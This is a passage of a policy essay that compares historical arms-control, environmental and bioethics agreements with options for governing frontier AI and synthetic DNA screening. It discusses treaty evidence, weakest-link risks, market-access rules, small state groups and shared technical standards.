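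The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons and wanted to catch up more than it wanted a freeze. It tested its first bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Some observers think Chinese AI developers now also want to catch up more than they want a freeze.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose if more countries followed, and a treaty to prevent that would not require either of them to give up any bombs. They drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

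The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members give up the right to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with nuclear power and medicine, and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs.

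A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and the inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%, a loss of 8 kilograms could be mistaken for measurement error. The inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

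Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material by checking a government's accounts. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but had a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members can choose whether to accept it. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

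India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. From 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology refused most sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. They exempted India in 2008. Staying out of the treaty therefore made nuclear technology harder to buy, but a large and useful country could negotiate an exemption.

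In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain the lower number, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, still gives the treaty a central role in preventing their spread.

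The promise to disarm has fared worse. In May 2026 the NPT review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was apparently an American demand to mention Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. A similar bargain over frontier AI would let the United States and China keep their most capable models while other countries accepted limits. Those countries would have good reason to ask for a firmer promise than the NPT's.

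### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has almost everything the BWC lacks, including compulsory declarations, routine inspections of private factories and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members.

The United States and Russia had nearly all the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention later declared. Neither had much to lose by giving them up, because gas drifts with the wind, protective suits make it less useful against a modern army, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, which killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds, had also shown what the weapons did to people.

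Industry was the difficult part, because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. The negotiators combined a ban based on purpose, like the BWC's, with lists of chemicals that trigger checks at set quantities. A company that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it, and one that makes more than ten tonnes is subject to inspection. Quantities are a useful guide because an army needs tonnes of such chemicals. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon. Many BWC negotiators feared that lists would narrow their ban, but the chemical convention shows that a treaty can have lists and still keep a broad ban.

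Chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and took part in trial runs, so they knew how to protect their secrets. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered the group that includes thiodiglycol. In the 1997 Senate ratification debate, the American chemical industry's association said its companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The drug companies that worried about the 2001 protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention probably had much less trade to lose than the chemical companies, and a stolen sample could do them more harm.

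The convention also makes inspections harder to block. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it, which is the reverse of the rule in the draft BWC protocol. But by 2025 no member had demanded one. A government that asks for an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and may face a similar demand itself.

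By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of the chemical weapons they had declared. But members have also been accused of using weapons they had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, less than a year after Russia had finished destroying its declared stock.

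When consensus fails, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 they voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Under a consensus rule like the Biological Weapons Convention's, Russia could have blocked both decisions.

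### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a first-person account, describes how they took their finding to politicians and the press as well as other scientists. The ozone hole over Antarctica became public knowledge in 1985, the year of the Vienna Convention, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

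A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of DuPont's revenue. It opposed strict limits until the mid-1980s, although it was well placed to sell substitutes. The substitutes were not ready for every use when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the protocol's deadlines gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

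The American government also had reason to cut CFCs without a promise from a rival. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would save Americans far more in avoided skin cancer than they cost, even if no other country joined. In the earlier games, a state that held back alone was worse off, so CFCs were a much easier problem.

Other countries might still have left the cuts to the Americans. The protocol made this unattractive by banning trade with non-members in CFCs and in some products that contained them. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by staying out, but would lose $40 million if all its trading partners belonged to the protocol, and proportionally less if only some did. If *s* is the share of its trade that is with members, staying out pays only while

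40*s* < 10

which means less than a quarter of its trade. Every country that joins raises *s* for the rest, so once membership passes a certain point, it can grow without further persuasion.

The threat was weaker against China and India, which had huge home markets and wanted to supply them with cheap refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund to help these countries pay for the switch to substitutes, and China and India joined within two years.

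Governments report their own production and trade of CFCs, and no inspectors visit the factories, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there then acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

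The original 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to cut CFCs by only half. Members have since strengthened it many times, partly through a rule that lets a two-thirds majority speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list and makes the decision binding on everyone. *World Ozone Day* (Banerjee, 2025) says the protocol now requires members to phase out around 100 substances. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) reports the first recorded fall in the atmospheric level of HCFCs, the temporary replacements for CFCs. According to IISD's account, the ozone agreements prevent an estimated two million cases of skin cancer a year, though any such figure depends on a model of what would have happened without them.

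### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 scientists from the United States and more than a dozen other countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause.

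They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work would require special rooms and equipment, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They would put off a few experiments, such as those using genes from highly dangerous organisms.

Governments then turned these ideas into rules without negotiating a treaty. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that bound the researchers it funded. Britain set up an advisory group to review experiments. Many other countries borrowed from the American or British rules. The two sets of rules differed in detail but were similar enough for scientists to work under either.

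Asilomar had favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and the precautions slowed their research without making them give up the field. Scientists also expected that if they did nothing, legislators would impose harsher limits. Colleagues and funders could punish offenders, and the American rules had some effect abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, an American doctor, treated patients in Israel and Italy with genetically altered cells without his university's approval, and the NIH cut some of his funding.

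They had no such power over a secret government programme. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering in weapons research.

It is also unclear whether scientists would have kept to the rules if the danger had been greater. The experiments caused no outbreaks, and governments relaxed most of the precautions from the late 1970s. Scientists never had to give up a profitable discovery because it was too dangerous, but AI developers might have to, with billions of dollars at stake and investors expecting returns.

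### Human cloning

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which would create a baby who was a genetic copy of another person. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty to ban it.

The negotiations failed over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never implant it. The United States, Costa Rica and many largely Catholic countries wanted to ban both research and reproductive cloning. They objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them, and feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable. Britain, China, Belgium and others allowed the research or wanted to keep it possible because they hoped it would lead to new treatments.

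In November 2003 a UN General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of human cloning. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that considered research cloning compatible with both could continue to allow it, and Britain said it would. Countries that voted against the declaration faced no penalty.

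Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of differing priorities. No state had a veto or a military lead to protect, and the talks never got as far as inspections. The countries agreed on one ban but failed to adopt it because some would accept it only together with another. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake by refusing to set up incident reporting until they settle who may stop a model's release.

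No one has produced a confirmed human clone, but the declaration probably had little to do with this. Dozens of countries have their own bans, few people want a cloned child, and the technique is unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

### The evidence on treaties in general

Five famous cases may give a misleading idea of how treaties usually perform. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effects of treaties across all fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects quantitatively. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine their results statistically.

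Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. Some treaties were even linked to worse outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

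Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for AI, where most international proposals rely on reports and shared information. Smaller negotiating groups also did better, perhaps because their members had to weaken the text less.

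Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none once they came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers think negotiating a treaty may itself change how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty would not have caused the change.

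There are other reasons for caution:

- The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers may have studied the ones with the best data.
- When nearly every country belongs to a treaty, as with the NPT, there are too few outsiders for a good comparison. A war or a weapons programme that never happened also leaves no data.
- To combine different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty (its standard error). An effect of 2 with an error of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with an error of 5 scores only 2. The scores therefore show how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, and say less about its size.
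- Governments choose whether to include sanctions. They may include them mostly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. That is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because poor data can also produce a finding of no measurable effect. The link between enforcement and effectiveness is more believable because it fits the cases. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cut non-members off from some trade, while countries could ignore the cloning declaration without penalty.

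### How far AI and biology meet the same conditions

The table takes conditions that helped the earlier agreements and compares them with frontier AI and biology today. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | NPT, ozone, Asilomar | Yes for training; no for models anyone can download | Partly for DNA suppliers; no for laboratories |
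| Low cost to the leaders | Chemical weapons, ozone | Yes for incident reports; no for limits on capability | Yes for DNA screening; no for opening biodefence sites |
| A safer way to keep the benefits | Ozone substitutes, nuclear power under inspection | Unclear for the most capable models | Yes for screening, since legitimate buyers still get their DNA |
| Something to count or measure | Plutonium, listed chemicals, CFCs in the air | Chips, but not copies of a model | Suppliers' answers to test orders, but not stocks of microbes |
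| A cost for staying out | Chemical weapons, ozone, partly the NPT | No common one, though chip exports could provide it | Almost none under the BWC |
| A reward for joining | NPT, ozone fund | Little on offer so far | In dispute in the pandemic talks |
| Harm that everyone could see | Gas attacks, ozone hole | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass deaths | Natural pandemics, but few deliberate attacks |

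Zaidi and Dafoe point to further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies develop most AI. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, so it can accept a limit. There is no obvious level at which more AI capability stops being useful.

The analogy is weakest because AI models can be copied. A tonne of nerve agent burned in front of OPCW inspectors was gone, whereas deleting an AI model achieves nothing if someone else has a copy. The Montreal Protocol could start late because the damage slowed when factories stopped making CFCs, but a limit on AI models that starts after a dangerous one is released cannot remove the copies people already have. Governments would still have some control over large models, since running them for many users takes many chips, but much less over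 a small biological model that runs on a single computer.

With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour can become about a million in ten hours and a trillion in twenty, so a government could appear to destroy its whole stock in front of inspectors, but keep one vial and regrow the rest. A contagious virus would also keep spreading after an attack, whereas a cloud of gas disperses. The most useful checks therefore come before a developer releases a model or a supplier ships the DNA.

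DNA screening is the closest match to the ozone case, but it lacks the Montreal Protocol's penalty for countries that don't join. Countries that require screening could create a similar penalty by refusing synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't screen, although buyers in other countries could still avoid the checks by using those suppliers.

A new treaty may not be necessary. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already provide a legal basis for compulsory screening. The resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges every country to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. States would only have to clarify that these duties include screening, but according to the article, even this would probably be hard to agree on in the present political climate.

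## Whether national rules, markets and small groups can replace a global standard

Rules that cover only some countries may protect nobody, because of the weakest-link problem. Gammack writes that voluntary cooperation can't secure an industry when "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work". He is arguing for an American law, but the same reasoning seems to support a universal one.

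### When one gap matters

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that protection depends on the weakest member only in some situations. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest section, so a high wall is wasted if the neighbour's is low. He contrasted this with several gun batteries firing at one incoming missile, where only the best shot counts because a single hit saves the city. Economists usually assume a third case, in which everyone's efforts add up.

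| What determines protection | Examples | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest member | A sea wall; keeping a dangerous AI model off the internet | Everyone who could fail |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting CFCs; collecting reports of AI incidents | As many as possible, but nobody in particular |
| The best effort | Designing a vaccine; writing good screening software | One capable country or organisation |

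Hirshleifer's islanders have a reason to maintain their sections of the dike, because their own land floods too, but a DNA supplier that skips screening keeps the revenue and bears almost none of the harm.

Suppose 20 companies sell synthetic DNA and each is 95% likely to screen orders, independently of the others. A buyer who picks a company at random has a 95% chance of being screened, but the chance that all 20 companies screen is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each company's likelihood of screening rose to 99%, the buyer's chance of being screened would rise by only four percentage points, while the chance that all 20 screen would rise to about 82%.

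Coverage therefore matters in different ways for careless and determined misuse. The risk from careless buyers, such as a researcher who orders a hazardous gene without thinking about it, depends on the share of orders that are checked, and rules in a few large countries can raise that share a lot. A determined person needs only one gap. Rules in a few countries leave many gaps, but a universal treaty would leave some too, because companies sometimes break the law. Even if 700 suppliers were each 99% reliable, the chance of no gap would be less than one in 1,000.

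Screening may still deter determined people even if some suppliers don't do it. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that risk would fall meaningfully once roughly 80% of suppliers screened, provided that outsiders could not tell which ones did not. Anyone planning an attack would then have to risk being reported to the police. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) makes 80% its target for 2030, and also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

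The 80% figure is a judgement about deterrence, and nobody has measured it. That deterrence relies on uncertainty, which is hard to combine with the public certification that honest buyers and foreign regulators need.

The gene synthesis consortium's members may already have 80% of the market, but Monrad and colleagues' target is 80% of companies, and only about a tenth of known suppliers visibly screen.

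Frontier AI has fewer possible weak links. If five developers were each independently 95% likely to take a precaution, the chance that all of them did would be 77%. That advantage will shrink as more companies become able to train frontier models. Even with few developers, one of them can make a dangerous model available to anyone by posting it for download.

### Market-access rules

In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide without a treaty. Phone chargers are a simple example. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone everywhere in 2023, presumably because making a separate European model wasn't worth the trouble. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

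- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal power to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules, so that a company that meets them can usually sell elsewhere too.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it easier to follow one rule everywhere than to maintain different versions.

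Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or sought agreements with the United States or China. The compute thresholds in laws outside the EU support this finding. California, New York and South Korea all chose 10^26 operations, the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, over the EU's 10^25.

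The last of Bradford's conditions is probably the main difficulty. Apple could not easily sell a different phone in each country, but an AI developer can block European users or leave a feature out of the European version. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing European regulation.

Some duties are harder to confine to Europe. If a developer tests a model for biological risk to satisfy the AI Office, the same model has been tested when it is sold in India, and better protection against theft helps wherever the customers are. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for testing and security than for release, since a company can obey a withdrawal order by withdrawing the model only in Europe. Most major developers have signed the European Code, and the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to conclude that the effect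 will never appear.

#### American rules for buying DNA

The United States has more influence over synthetic DNA. Hopkins estimates that American customers make 30–40% of worldwide purchases, and argues that suppliers anywhere would have to screen orders to keep those customers. On this view, American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

That estimate is for a rule covering the whole American market, while NSTM-6 binds only federally funded buyers. Hopkins cites an estimate that 75% of American life-science research has federal funding. If the same share of purchases were federally funded, the policy would directly cover 75% of that 30–40%, or about 23–30% of the world's purchases. The real figure is probably lower, because drug companies are among the largest buyers.

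Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was calling for such a purchasing condition in 2019, when she told KPBS (2019) that it would turn screening from a burden on companies into an advantage. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that after the government adopted one, she pointed out that it applies only in the United States.

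How far the effect spreads depends on how suppliers screen their orders. A German company that installs screening software for its American orders can run it on all its orders at little extra cost. But expert review and customer checks cost money each time, so the company could save by doing them only for buyers with American grants. NSTM-6 says that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages the screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this.

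Foreign suppliers also have to believe the rule will last. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could undermine the incentive to screen. Suppliers had already seen how this could happen when confusion arose over the 2024 framework.

China is the hardest test. Two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the consortium, which Hopkins treats as evidence that commercial incentives can work where diplomacy is difficult. But the United States is closing its market to some Chinese biotechnology companies. The BIOSECURE Act restricts the use of federal money to buy from "biotechnology companies of concern", and the US budget office is due to publish the first list of them by 18 December, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). If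 a Chinese supplier can't sell to federally funded laboratories however well it screens, it has no reason to seek American certification.

Market-access rules don't need the consent of other governments, so none can veto them. They can also work when governments' priorities differ, since a company may comply to make sales even if its own government ranks the risk low. Verification is easier too, because a company that wants a certificate has reason to cooperate with an auditor. Rivalry remains a problem, as the restrictions on Chinese companies show, and a new government could still drop the rule.

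### Small groups of states

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies. Several governments responded with export controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer that one country turned away could go to another. In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met to coordinate their controls. The resulting Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the EU.

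The group has no treaty or inspectors. Its members agree on lists of goods to control, which since the early 1990s have included pathogens, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters. Each member requires its exporters to get a licence for listed goods. If one member refuses a sale because it suspects a weapons programme, it informs the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This rule deals directly with the weakest-link problem, but only among members.

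The lists have spread well beyond the group. The EU wrote them into its export law, and in 2002 China, which is not a member, introduced controls on biological exports that closely resemble them. The number of weapons the controls prevented is much harder to estimate, because buyers who give up rarely leave a record. The controls probably made weapons programmes slower and more expensive without stopping determined governments. Syria, for instance, still built a large chemical arsenal.

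Poorer countries have long complained that a group of mostly rich countries decides what everyone else may buy. Iran and others argue that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced such weapons and have a right under Article X to trade for peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory outside the group may wait months for a fermenter that a laboratory in a member country could get more easily. Members of the group reply that they refuse very few licences, and that the convention's Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. But the number of refusals does not count buyers who never applied or exporters who avoided the paperwork by selling elsewhere.

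India was one of the critics, but it joined the group in 2018. Its admission shows that a club can accept a critic, which gives outsiders some reason to adopt the club's rules. India's decision to join does not prove the complaint wrong, because India also wanted easier trade and recognition as a responsible exporter.

The group's export controls have also divided BWC negotiators for decades. A small group can therefore make a universal agreement harder to reach, even while it does some of what that agreement would do.

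A comparable group for AI would need members that control what the group wants to restrict. The countries behind the Norwegian–Finnish call have large markets but few frontier developers. They could use the same tests and set the same conditions on government purchases, but could not decide what American and Chinese companies train. The American-led "Pax Silica" brings together countries with important parts of the chip supply chain, but Chatham House describes its purpose as supply-chain security and economic advantage, so its members have not agreed to any safety rule by joining.

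Small groups reduce the problem of differing priorities by choosing like-minded members, and outsiders cannot veto their decisions. Members may still be able to, as in the Australia Group, which works by consensus. Verification remains an obstacle, since nobody inspects how strictly each member issues export licences. Rivalry is also still an obstacle, because a state outside the group may see the group's controls as an attempt to hold it back, as China does with American chip controls.

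### Technical standards and shared tools

Good screening software is a best-effort good in Hirshleifer's sense, because one organisation can write it for everyone. NTI and the World Economic Forum began developing such software, the Common Mechanism, which IBBIS in Geneva now offers to suppliers for free. A supplier can run it on its own computers, so customers' designs do not have to leave the company.

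Politics also influenced the design of the Common Mechanism. Zakaria and colleagues explain that experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and that its Swiss base is meant to keep it from looking like any one country's system. IBBIS also runs a consortium on screening standards, which tries to get suppliers and regulators to use the same definitions.

A small supplier may still find the whole process too demanding. Zakaria and colleagues warn that if guidance treats the most advanced checks as an entry requirement, suppliers in countries without rules may not start at all. They would let a company begin with:

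- a basic sequence check;
- confirmation of the customer's institutional email and delivery address;
- records of orders and screening results;
- a named person to handle concerns.

The company could add stricter checks later. This is a low standard, but in a weakest-link problem, getting the least careful suppliers to do something may reduce risk more than improving the best ones.

The 36% figure for the 20 suppliers holds only if they fail independently. If they all shared software that worked 95% of the time, there would be no gap 95% of the time, but a failure would affect all 20 at once. Somebody therefore has to pay for updates and make sure that suppliers install them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* suggests that India could sell this maintenance cheaply to laboratories across the Global South, much as its drug companies already serve demanding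 foreign customers.

#### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard such as ISO 20688-2 becomes binding when a law or contract cites it. For example, a university's purchasing contract can require suppliers to meet the standard, including its recommendations on pathogen screening and customer checks. A supplier that ships a gene without doing the checks has broken the contract, and the university can refuse to pay or find another supplier. A government can do the same nationwide by putting the condition in every research grant.

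The EU AI Act also uses technical standards. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that its method meets those requirements.

Trade law gives governments a further reason to cite international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on an international standard if a suitable one exists. If a regulation follows such a standard for a purpose such as safety, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade. Hopkins suggests that trade agreements could then require countries to recognize each other's screening certificates, with the ISO standard as a common technical language.

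No single country can block an ISO standard. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national bodies vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Influence still depends on who can afford to send experts to the meetings, so a poorer country may vote on a text that its experts had no part in writing. Hopkins counts NIST's chairing of the US advisory group to the biotechnology committee as an American advantage.

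Britain's AI Security Institute gives away its AI testing software, Inspect, and the international network of institutes is working on common testing methods. A government could cite such a method in a law or purchasing contract once it was reliable enough.

No single state can veto standards and shared tools, and they avoid most of the problems caused by rivalry between states. American and Chinese experts can write a test together without either country giving up a technical lead, although they may disagree about sharing the most sensitive test questions. Governments still have different priorities, and making software free does not give an uninterested government a reason to require it. Compliance is also still hard to verify, since a supplier can install the software and ignore its warnings, and an AI developer can leave out a bad result.

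### Whether common rules would come too early

There is a case for not adopting a global standard yet. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argues that formal regulations are slow to write and hard to update as technology advances, and recommends voluntary guidelines backed by government policy. The history of DNA screening supports this concern. If a treaty had set the minimum screening length at 200 base pairs, as the first American guidance did, officials might have needed every member's agreement to lower it to 50.

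Differing rules also let governments learn from each other. After a few years, officials could see whether New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports brought earlier warnings than California's 15 days, or just incomplete reports. Before making their own companies pay for yearly audits, other states can find out whether Illinois's audits catch any problems. A worldwide rule adopted in 2026 would have prevented these comparisons.

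Common test methods make it easier for governments to experiment with different limits, because they can compare rules only if they measure the results in the same way. Suppose two countries use the same test of how much a model helps with dangerous biology, scored from 0 to 100. One bans any model that scores above 60, and the other allows scores up to 80. A model that scores 70 is legal only in the second country, and both governments can watch what happens there. If each country had used its own test, they would not know whether one limit was stricter than the other.

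Incident reports are also more useful if countries adopt a common format early. If the same fault in a model causes one strange failure a year in each of six countries, each regulator sees an isolated case, but someone who reads all six reports in the same format may recognise the pattern. The common form could start with the four items that California and New York already share. Governments would also need a common definition of an incident, which the channel between the United States and China still lacks.

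A shared test can be bad too, and developers may learn to do well on it without making their models safer. Governments could reduce this danger by giving each version of the test an expiry date and letting institutes run additional tests. They would still need to keep some questions unchanged to compare this year's models with last year's.

Countries have better reasons to differ on thresholds. A country with good disease surveillance and plenty of vaccine capacity can tolerate a little more biological risk than one without, and some governments will accept more danger in exchange for cheaper medicines or faster growth. The UN framework convention that Singapore suggested could allow for this by requiring members to use common tests and report incidents, while leaving thresholds to later texts or national law.

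This freedom works best for models that stay on a company's servers. If Germany has a stricter limit than Brazil, the developer can refuse German customers and serve Brazilian ones. But if the developer lawfully posts the model in Brazil for anyone to download, people in Germany can get a copy too, so Brazil has in effect set the limit for both countries.
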